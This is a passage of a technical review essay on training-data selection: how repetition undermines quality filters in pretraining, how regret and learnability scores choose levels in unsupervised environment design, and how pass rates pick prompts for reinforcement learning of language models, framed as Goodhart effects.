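Here d is the error that no amount of training removes, a is a constant, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. They then assume that b shrinks towards zero with repetition. For a sample that the model has already seen k times, it is

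b · (½)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of showings after which b has halved. They ranked the pairs by a second similarity score and fitted the formula to each tenth separately. The best tenth had a b of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was when new. A half-life of 4, for example, would bring −0.18 to −0.09 by the fifth showing.

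The best threshold therefore depended on the length of training. According to the fitted curves, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, is highest with the top tenth of the data for training runs of up to about 100 million samples, with the top fifth up to about 350 million, and with the top 30 per cent after that.

The figure of 32 showings may not hold for other datasets. CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of pairs. Goyal and colleagues accept that the reversal might come much later with a pool ten times as large.

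### The whole crawl against five filters

The most direct test for language models is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The last column of the table is calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | What the filter does | Share kept | Passes in 10 billion training tokens |
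|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | – | 100% | 15 |
| Stop words | Requires at least two common English words | 50.4% | 30 |
| Repetition | Removes pages with many duplicate lines or phrases | 45.3% | 33 |
| English | Removes pages that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% | 53 |
| RefinedWeb | Combines these three with similar rules | 13% | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 710 |

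Goyal and colleagues gave every dataset the same amount of training. Mohri and colleagues instead asked how low the loss could go on each dataset with unlimited compute. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and compared the best results, so training on a small filtered set could stop before repetition did any harm. They also tuned weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero at each step and so discourages memorisation.

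For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool was the worst dataset at low compute but eventually beat all five filtered versions, measured by average loss on three other text collections. The larger the model, the sooner the pool overtook the filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, the pool seemed unlikely ever to overtake any of them except DCLM-Baseline, although the model was still improving after 100 billion training tokens. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but roughly agreed.

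About 14 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of a small pool, might be too little text to train any language model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. This was more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the pool to find out how much bad text a model can tolerate. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. The second was real web pages from outside the pool with their words shuffled.

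Both kinds harmed the 15-million-parameter model, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, adding shuffled pages gave a lower loss than the pool alone, except with the largest addition. That addition was eight times the size of the pool, and its loss was still higher than the pool's at the end of training.

Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. In Mohri and colleagues' example, a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" links France with Paris. The random strings contain no such information, and the larger models mostly came close to the original loss with them but did not beat it.

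The shuffled pages also reduced repetition. In 11 billion training tokens, a model makes about 16 passes over the original pool. Adding shuffled pages totalling twice the pool's size reduces this to about 5.5 passes. Adding random strings reduces the repetition of real text in the same way, but it did not bring the same consistent gain, so most of the benefit of the shuffled pages probably came from what the model learned from them.

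### From a small pool to the whole crawl

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion tokens in the crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled from. They therefore compared the unfiltered text with RefinedWeb again, using pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a billion-parameter model with the smallest pool, the unfiltered text needed about one pass to beat RefinedWeb's best result. It needed three passes with a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model with the largest pool, the unfiltered text never beat RefinedWeb's best result.

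Extrapolating these trends suggests that training on the whole crawl would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Mohri and colleagues obtained similar figures from two assumptions, one fixing the training tokens per parameter at 600 and the other fixing the number of passes at four. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossover would need about 2,000 times as much compute. They also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

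The projection extrapolates a trend measured on pools of up to 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. It also applies only to RefinedWeb, not to the stricter DCLM-Baseline or to future filters. A larger crawl also contains proportionally more duplicates, as Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found for DCLM-Baseline in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. Near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of one version of the dataset and 83 per cent of another built from twenty times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their pools were too small to test this.

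False statements may be an exception to the rule that large models can cope with bad text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. In every subject, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Four subjects are a small sample, and the ratio may be lower for rare or disputed facts.

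They also derive when a filter would help with such errors. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, and let ρ be the filter's rate of keeping wrong text divided by its rate of keeping right text. In their simple model, filtering lowers the loss on that question by

−log(p + (1 − p) · ρ)

If half the relevant text is right and the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, the gain is 0.29. If 95 per cent is right, the gain from the same filter is only 0.025. A very strict filter may remove nearly all the correct pages on a rare topic, which can push ρ above 1 and make the filter harmful.

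### When ten passes beat one

Fang and colleagues found that, at lower compute, repeating a smaller dataset could give better results than a single pass over a larger one. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which contains DCLM-Baseline and is about ten times as large. Both used the same number of training tokens. Across several compute budgets, the ten passes gave better average results on 22 tasks, provided that the researchers increased weight decay.

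The next table shows how much this adjustment mattered. It gives the average task score of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, so more passes mean less unique text.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

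With the usual setting, the result after ten passes is 0.061 worse than after one pass. Choosing the best setting for each row reduces the gap to 0.027. How quickly a sample loses value therefore depends partly on the training method, and a poorly tuned comparison can make a strict filter look worse than it is.

This result is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' findings. At its largest scale, Fang and colleagues' comparison trained the model on a single pass over 20 tokens of RefinedWeb per parameter. The nearest case in Mohri and colleagues' study is the billion-parameter model with a pool of 10 billion tokens, or ten per parameter, where the looser dataset needed about ten passes to outperform the stricter one. It did so after a single pass only where the pool held less than one token per parameter. Fang and colleagues also expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over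 DCLM-Baseline when data is much scarcer than compute.

The German result in *Repetition over Diversity* is also consistent with this, since training on 100 billion tokens meant only about 3.6 passes over a filtered core of 28 billion.

Developers can repeat some kept pages more often than others. Fang and colleagues tested a case with too little unique text to fill the training budget, where even their most varied selection used each document about three times. They got the best results by giving higher-scoring documents more copies, up to five. This scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks, compared with 40.4 for taking the top documents with equal numbers of copies. When unique text was plentiful, one copy of each top document did as well as anything else. The differences are small, but they match the earlier illustration, where the good sample was worth showing three times but not seven.

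### Too many repeats, or room for junk?

Mohri and colleagues' results may arise because models learn all they can from the filtered text, or because larger models have enough capacity to learn from good text without interference from junk.

Mohri and colleagues support the capacity explanation with a theorem about a simple linear model that can represent only a limited number of patterns. Suppose the data contains three patterns, with strengths of 3 for everyday prose, 2 for junk and 1 for science. If the model can represent only two patterns, it learns prose and junk, and removing the junk lets it learn science, but if it can represent all three, it learns science anyway and the junk does no harm.

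However, this theorem assumes unlimited data, and under it junk can at best become harmless. The theorem could explain why the unfiltered pool catches up with the filtered sets, but not why it beats them. The model must learn something from the discarded text that it would not learn from more passes over the kept text for the unfiltered pool to come out ahead.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed raw crawl text with the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline in different proportions and trained small models on each mixture for different numbers of passes. For the same number of passes, a higher share of filtered text consistently gave a lower loss. But one pass over raw text gave a lower loss than 32 passes over filtered text. The quality score had ranked the two kinds of text correctly, but repeating the filtered text this much reversed their order. Jha, Li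 and colleagues suspect that moderate filtering with moderate repetition would beat both extremes.

Model size also affects the cost of repetition, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the loss as if repeated text were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

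P · R · N / U

where P is a fitted constant, R the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Because the penalty keeps growing, another pass can eventually make the model worse, whereas in the illustration each extra showing still had some value. A strict filter raises the penalty twice over, since it increases R and reduces U. If the full pool allows one pass, keeping a tenth of it gives R = 9 and a penalty of 90 · P · N / U, with U now the size of the full pool. Keeping a twentieth gives 380 · P · N / U, so halving the kept share roughly quadruples the penalty.

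The penalty also grows with N, so a larger model may prefer a looser filter simply because it overfits repeated text sooner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, reach a similar conclusion with a different formula. They assume that after R showings a model has learned a share

1 − exp(−λR / log K)

of what a document can teach. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ grows with the size of the model. For 300 billion training tokens drawn from a pool of 500 billion, their formula recommends taking 76 per cent from the best twentieth of the documents for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but only 55 per cent for one with 7 billion. That means about nine and six and a half showings of each top document. Most of these recipes are predictions, although the one they tested, for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, did beat their preset mixtures.

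Liu and colleagues assign each quality level the same value for models of every size, so their formula doesn't account for larger models having more capacity to absorb junk. Repetition alone can therefore explain why larger models do better with looser filters. But it can't explain why junk harmed the 15-million-parameter model in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, since adding junk meant fewer repeats of the real text. Most plausibly, both capacity and repetition matter, because junk harms small models and large models exhaust or memorise a small filtered set sooner.

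Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Jha and colleagues' smallest models, repetition began to hurt mixtures of experts at about four passes and dense models at about eight. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including those not in use for a given token. Strict filters may therefore fail sooner in mixtures of experts, unless junk harms them differently than it harms dense models.

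Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, at a setting of 1.0, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. It helped little in tests by Jha and colleagues, who went no higher than 0.4. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped the mixtures of experts, but no method made repeated text as good as new text.

Documents can repeat each other without being exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that for more capable models, documents with the same meaning produce the same gradients and so act like duplicates. A filter that favours one kind of page could then cause more repetition than we would find by counting passes over the data.

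### More training without stronger selection

In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the same filter won at 128 million samples and lost at 450 million, although the pairs it kept and their scores had not changed. If Goodhart's law is about selecting too hard, it is not obvious that the law applies here. None of these studies of repetition classifies its result as a type of Goodhart effect, and Mohri and colleagues mention the law only when they cite Gao.

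The causal effect fits this case better than the regressional and extremal effects, which don't fit because both depend on which samples the score selects. Training on the kept pairs uses up their learning value, so eventually the model would learn less from them than from the discarded pairs, which had lower scores. Acting on the score causes this reversal. The case is still unusual because the intervention changes only the goal, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's examples it changes the metric or a cause that the metric shares with the goal.

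One can also argue that a repeated sample's loss of value is just diminishing returns. On this view, the score correctly measures the value of a sample's first showing, and the mistake is using it to value the thirty-second. The argument is convincing when only the length of training changes, since samples lose value under uniform sampling too.

It is less convincing when a developer tightens the filter and keeps the length of training fixed, because the filter then determines how often each sample repeats. Suppose every sample that passes is worth 1.0 at first and loses 20 per cent of its remaining value with each showing, as in the illustration. If training is as long as one pass over the full pool, keeping half of the pool gives an average value of 0.90 per showing, and keeping a tenth gives 0.45. The average halves even though the score is right about every sample.

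If a page of poor text harms a small model but helps a larger one, its learning value has changed because the learner has changed, not because anyone used the score. The change makes a filter tuned on small models out of date, but it is not a Goodhart effect.

Where repetition is the problem, the score could account for it. In the illustration, multiplying the good sample's score by 0.8 after each showing would make training switch to fresh samples after the third showing. In practice the right factor is hard to know because it depends on the model and the training method. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it also varies with the kind of text, and that no single number of repeats is safe for all kinds.

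## Do scores for whole training levels fail in the same way?

Some simulated environments can generate an almost unlimited number of levels, such as mazes with different walls. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses the levels on which an agent, the student, trains. The simplest teacher draws levels at random, which corresponds to uniform sampling. A teacher that picks the levels with the lowest return (total reward) tends to choose impossible ones.

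Many teachers therefore choose levels by regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the student's own return. Regret is zero on levels the student has mastered and on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails. There is also a theoretical guarantee that if the teacher maximises regret and the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone, the student's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it.

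### Two estimates of regret

Computing regret exactly requires the best possible policy for each level, which is usually unknown. One method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and taking the difference between the two agents' returns. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED's teacher often produced simple tracks on a car-racing task that happened to favour the second agent.

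A common alternative is prioritised level replay (PLR), which scores random levels, stores the highest-scoring ones in a buffer and replays them. Its original score was the average size of the student's value errors, much like the |δ| in PER. Jiang and colleagues noted that this score does not generally correspond to regret, and used two other estimates of regret.

Positive value loss (PVL) uses the TD-errors δₜ from an episode of T steps:

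PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ, 0)

The inner sum covers step t and all later steps. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later errors count. At λ = 0, PVL is the average TD-error with negative values counted as zero.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the student's predicted values with the highest return it has achieved on the level so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

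Jiang and colleagues describe PVL as highly biased because its targets depend on the student's current policy. MaxMC removes some of this bias by using a return the student actually achieved.

### How random levels earn high scores

Both estimates can reward chance. The papers that use them do not make the following calculations, which depend on simplified assumptions.

Suppose the student already plays a level perfectly and predicts its average return correctly, but the rewards are partly random. Its regret is zero. If each TD-error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the clipped error has an average of

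E[max(δ, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

Averaging over a long episode does not remove this noise, because the clipping happens before the averaging. A larger λ increases the noise. If the errors are independent and the episode is long, the inner sum has a standard deviation of σ / √(1 − (γλ)²). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 2.9σ, so the level scores about 1.17σ.

MaxMC has a different problem, which is that the best of several random returns tends to rise with the number of attempts. The table shows the average MaxMC score of a level with no regret, assuming that attempts are independent, the student's policy does not change, and the student always predicts the true average return.

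| Attempts | Normal returns, σ = 1 | Win (1) or loss (0) with equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |

By the fourth attempt, the level with normal returns outranks a predictable level with a regret of 1. Its high score leads to more replay, which raises the score further. The growth slows with each attempt and stops if returns have an upper limit, as in the last column.

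In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the noise in PVL is a regressional effect. The growth of MaxMC looks like a causal effect, specifically direct manipulation of the metric, because replaying a level raises its score without changing its regret. The papers on regret estimates do not use these terms.

In a deterministic level, luck can come only from the student's own choice of actions. A high return therefore proves that the level allows it, so it is reasonable to use the best return so far to estimate regret. If regret estimates also fail on deterministic levels, the failure must have a cause other than luck.

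### What the estimates track in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on deterministic levels in JaxNav, a simulation where a robot without a map must reach a goal using laser distance readings, its own velocity and the goal's direction. They took the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

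They also compared the scores with what they call learnability:

p · (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the student's attempts that solve the level. Learnability is 0 for levels that the student always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for levels that it solves on half its attempts.

MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already solved. If every level is solvable and success earns a return of 1, regret is 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success rate ranks levels in the wrong direction. The paper's summary says that the estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret, but a slight correlation for one agent in one environment is weaker evidence than that suggests.

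Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause, because the robot sees too little of a level to predict its return. A calculation supports this. Suppose each attempt is a single step with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the student correctly predicts its success rate p, a success produces a TD-error of 1 − p and a failure produces −p. With negative errors clipped to zero, the average error is p · (1 − p), which equals the learnability. Once the student has solved the level at least once, MaxMC is 1 − p, which equals the regret.

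Now suppose the student cannot tell three solvable levels apart and predicts a return of 0.7 for each.

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PVL now ranks the mastered level first, and MaxMC gives it the same score as the level that the student solves half the time. Neither gives a high score to the level with the most regret.

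### Choosing levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues give an intuitive argument for scoring levels by p · (1 − p) when only reaching the goal earns a reward. Here p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the most the success rate can still improve, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. They also cite Tzannetos and colleagues, who proved for two simple learning settings that choosing the level with the highest p · (1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

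Sampling for Learnability (SFL) estimates p directly instead of relying on predicted values. By default, it runs the current student on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability in a buffer. It then makes 50 training updates, taking half the levels from the buffer and half at random, before refreshing the buffer.

To test how robust the students were, Rutherford and colleagues ran each one 10 times on 10,000 random solvable levels and picked out the levels where it did worst. They then ran it on these levels again and reported only the new results. The first results would have been too low, because some levels would be among the worst only through bad luck.

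On single-robot JaxNav, SFL had a higher success rate on the worst levels than random selection, PLR and ACCEL (a version of PLR that also makes small changes to high-scoring levels). The methods performed similarly on average across all levels. SFL also did better on the worst levels of Minigrid, a standard set of small grid mazes, although most methods did about equally well on its hand-designed test mazes.

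Another comparison suggests that the problem was with the regret estimates, not regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted the teacher to solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the student did as well as with SFL. With impossible levels included, the same score performed poorly because it prioritised them.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these results, and researchers now also use it to choose prompts for training language models.

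Rutherford and colleagues limit their learnability score, p · (1 − p), to deterministic levels with two outcomes. The score is the variance of a win-or-lose outcome, and it does not show whether the variation comes from the student or the level. If a coin flip decides the outcome, the student wins half its attempts whatever it does, so the level gets the highest possible score even though the student can learn nothing from it.

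### Regret that training cannot reduce

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to how much a student can learn from a level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and failing earns −1. The student can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, but the best policy for each maze earns 1. The student's regret is therefore 1 on both mazes, however long it trains.

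Always turning left would reduce regret to 0 on one maze but raise it to 2 on the other, so guessing gives the lowest worst-case regret.

The problem is that regret compares the student with a policy that knows which maze it is in. Averaged over the two mazes, it has two parts:

regret = (best return knowing the maze − best return without knowing it) + (best return without knowing it − student's return)

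The first part is irreducible, like the variance in a squared TD-error, and only the second part can shrink with training. In the T-mazes, the first part is 1 and the second is 0.

If ordinary mazes with regret of at most 0.9 are also available, the teacher will still choose the T-mazes. The student then stops improving on mazes it could learn to solve, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation. This resembles an extremal effect, because the highest-scoring levels have no learning value while some lower-scoring levels do.

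Beukman and colleagues used exact regret in their experiments, so poor estimates of regret could not explain the results. When T-mazes were available, PLR trained the student almost exclusively on them, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another experiment, the teacher could blindfold the student and did so almost all the time, although the student still learned to solve many test mazes.

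The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The teacher could show or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. A student that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while its regret when the answer is visible is at most 2. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden. Its student guessed as well as possible on those levels, but failed when it was shown the answer.

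Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on high-regret levels as usual. It then builds a new buffer that excludes levels the student can't distinguish from the earlier ones, and trains only on situations that did not occur before. It can repeat this several times. In the lever game, its student always chose correctly when the answer was visible. On four simulated robots, where some levels required an action the robot could not know, average returns were between 193 and 344 with ReMiDi and between −50 and 126 with PLR.

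Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest that imperfect regret estimates may have partly hidden the problem, so a more accurate estimate could make stagnation worse. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can occur in which levels, and that information may be impractical to obtain outside small simulations.

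Learnability would not necessarily solve the problem. A student that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so the mazes get the maximum score of 0.25. But it succeeds only one time in 64 when levers are hidden, so those levels score about 0.015 and the teacher would soon prioritise levels with visible levers.

### Newer estimates

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, extend learnability to levels with more than two outcomes. They found that the standard deviation of a level's returns, a natural way to do this, can also be large when the student does very badly. They therefore multiply it by a factor that is largest when the level's average return is close to the average over all levels. They intend the score for deterministic levels, since randomness would also increase the standard deviation.

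The teacher in their method, NCC, gradually adjusts the probability of choosing each level. NCC with learnability as the score clearly beat earlier methods on XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with varying rules. But on the worst solvable Minigrid levels, NCC with exact regret did much better than any other method, including NCC with learnability. This is consistent with the T-maze result, because exact regret is a more useful score when one policy can do well on nearly every level.

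*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second error to PVL. It trains a model to predict what happens after each action, and gives higher scores to levels where the predictions are poor. It also favours levels whose selection is followed by a drop in the estimated difficulty of the levels replayed next. This drop comes closer to measuring learning value than regret does, because it accounts for effects on other levels.

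After 10,000 updates each, TRACED solved 22 per cent more test mazes than ACCEL and used 6 per cent more computing time. In a separate test of the weights, the average success rate was 70 per cent with equal weights, 60 per cent without the prediction error and 50 per cent without the drop in difficulty. With the prediction error at 100 times its normal weight, the success rate fell to 7 per cent.

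Both additions could also reward chance, though Cho, Im and colleagues did not test for this. No model can predict a random event, so prediction error can stay high without anything to learn, as in the noisy TV problem. Estimated difficulty can also drop when the student has learned nothing, because levels with unusually high estimates are more likely to be replayed and their next estimates will tend to be lower.

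Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that PVL measures the wrong kind of surprise. It gives high scores to levels where the student does better than expected, whereas difficult levels should more often make it do worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), compares the highest value estimate along part of an episode with what the student ended up with. They set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level, because overestimated values could otherwise give impossible levels high scores.

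For a single step, MNA's main term is

max(V(s), r + γV(s′)) − (r + γV(s′)) = max(−δ, 0)

This term mirrors the one in PVL. If the TD-errors are normal noise with mean zero, it also averages 0.40σ, so bad luck raises a level's MNA score just as good luck raises its PVL score. Mead and colleagues' derivation assumes a deterministic environment, where this problem doesn't arise.

On Minigrid, MNA gave better results than PVL and MaxMC with both PLR and ACCEL. The difference was larger in a version where the student sometimes needs a key to open a locked door. PLR did very badly there with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it was the best of the methods that rely on random levels. SFL also did poorly, so learnability is not always the best score even when levels are deterministic. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability leaves out useful information because it depends only on the outcome of an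 episode. A teacher that used MNA to build each maze while the student explored it did better still, but training took about four times as long.

### Learning the wrong odds

Choosing levels can also mislead a student by changing how often hidden chance events occur in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

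In one of their tasks, the student goes through up to eight rooms and must then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level shows which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In the real distribution, the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time, but always choosing the banana is better because it earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

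The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 (about 77 per cent) of the time. If the teacher raises that share to 80 per cent, the apple earns 2.4 on average and the banana 2. The student learns to choose the apple, and the student's average return in the real distribution falls from 3 to 2.1.

Selecting levels by regret leads the teacher to make such changes. A student that always chooses the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the teacher selects apple levels. Once the student switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the teacher selects those instead. In the experiment, the odds under PLR swung widely during training, and PLR performed worse than random level selection.

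This is a causal Goodhart effect if one counts the student's beliefs as part of the system, although Jiang and colleagues do not describe it that way. Changing the odds is harmless if the student can see the relevant fact before it has to act. If it can't, its best action depends on an average over the possibilities:

value of a policy = Σ P(θ | τ) · V(policy | τ, θ)

Here θ is the hidden fact and τ is everything the student has seen and done so far. A teacher that changes how often each θ occurs also changes P(θ | τ), which may change the best action.

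The simplest correction is to let the teacher choose only the visible features of a level and to draw the hidden ones from their real distribution. In the fruit task, the teacher could still increase the number of rooms gradually, and the student learned to solve more complex levels. But this correction prevents the teacher from giving extra practice with rare hidden dangers.

SAMPLR, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduce in the same paper, avoids this limitation. The teacher can choose any level, but the student does not learn from what actually happens there. Instead, at each step, SAMPLR does the following:

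1. It draws a possible hidden state using the real odds, given what the student has seen so far.
2. It simulates the student's action from that state.
3. It trains the student on the simulated reward and next state.

SAMPLE, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's correction for prioritised replay, uses a similar idea when it redraws the outcome of a selected state and action.

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR on a racing game with invisible patches of ice. In the real distribution, about 6 per cent of the track is icy on average. The table shows average returns on new tracks, with the simpler correction labelled "Real odds".

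| Ice on track | Random levels | PLR | PLR with real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The two corrections worked equally well under normal conditions, but SAMPLR did better on icier tracks. PLR chose less ice than random selection did, probably because tracks without ice allow higher returns and therefore more regret. One might have expected the opposite, with PLR choosing too much ice and making the student overcautious. The direction of the shift depends on the score and can be hard to predict.

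SAMPLR requires knowledge of the real odds and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. In the racing test, a second simulator served as a perfect model of the first, so the results do not show how well SAMPLR would work with a learned model. SAMPLR's guarantee also assumes that the teacher keeps choosing every kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation can violate this assumption, because the teacher may end up choosing only levels with irreducible regret.

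## Do pass rates pick the right prompts for training language models?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. The model attempts each problem, called a prompt, several times. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running tests on its code. Generating the attempts often takes most of the computing time, so developers try to use that time on prompts the model can still learn from. They commonly score each prompt by its pass rate p, the share of attempts that succeed, and favour prompts with p near one half. This is the same idea as choosing training levels by learnability.

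### Why one half

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular RLVR algorithm, the update depends on how each attempt compares with the other attempts at the same prompt. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

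*ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the chance that G attempts include both successes and failures:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a prompt with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With two attempts, this reduces to 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score. With eight attempts, the curve is much flatter around p = 0.5. The chance is 0.992 at p = 0.5 and still 0.832 at p = 0.2 or 0.8, but it falls to 0.337 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 as suitable for full-strength training.

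Baroian and Berger (2026) give another argument in *Prompt Replay*, based on the size of the gradient. For a small step, the expected improvement on a prompt is proportional to the gradient's squared length, which they factor into the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its parameters and the mean squared advantage. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the mean squared advantage is the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), which is largest when the pass rate p is one half.

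The derivation assumes that the two factors are independent. It also covers only improvement on the prompt itself, so the score, like the TD-error, doesn't measure whether the update helps on other problems. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same mean squared advantage. The case for a pass rate of one half then rests mainly on the chance of getting a mixed group, which varies little across the middle range of pass rates.

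### Eight attempts are a small sample

A pass rate measured on a few attempts depends partly on luck. Suppose that in a pool of 10,000 prompts, 95 per cent have a true pass rate of 0.9 and 5 per cent have 0.5, and a developer keeps prompts with three to five successes in eight attempts. The table shows what the developer keeps.

| Successes in 8 | True pass rate 0.9 | True pass rate 0.5 | Share at 0.9 |
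|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 109 | 3% |
| 4 | 44 | 137 | 24% |
| 5 | 314 | 109 | 74% |
| All kept | 362 | 355 | 50% |

An easy prompt has less than a 4 per cent chance of passing the filter, but easy prompts are so common that they make up half of those kept. The kept prompts have an average measured pass rate of 0.55, but their average true pass rate is about 0.70.

This is a fairly mild regressional effect. The average true value of p(1 − p) rises from 0.10 in the whole pool to 0.17 among the kept prompts, so the filter helps, although the average estimated from their measured pass rates is higher, at 0.24.

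Sixteen attempts with the same limits (six to ten successes) would cut the share of easy prompts to 7 per cent but take twice as much compute. Shrinkage takes less. As *MaPP* (2026) describes, prompt-selection methods often estimate each pass rate with a Bayesian update from a uniform distribution. For five successes in eight, this moves the estimate only from 0.625 to 0.60, whereas the true average for such prompts in the example is 0.80. The starting distribution has to reflect the pool, in which most prompts are easy.

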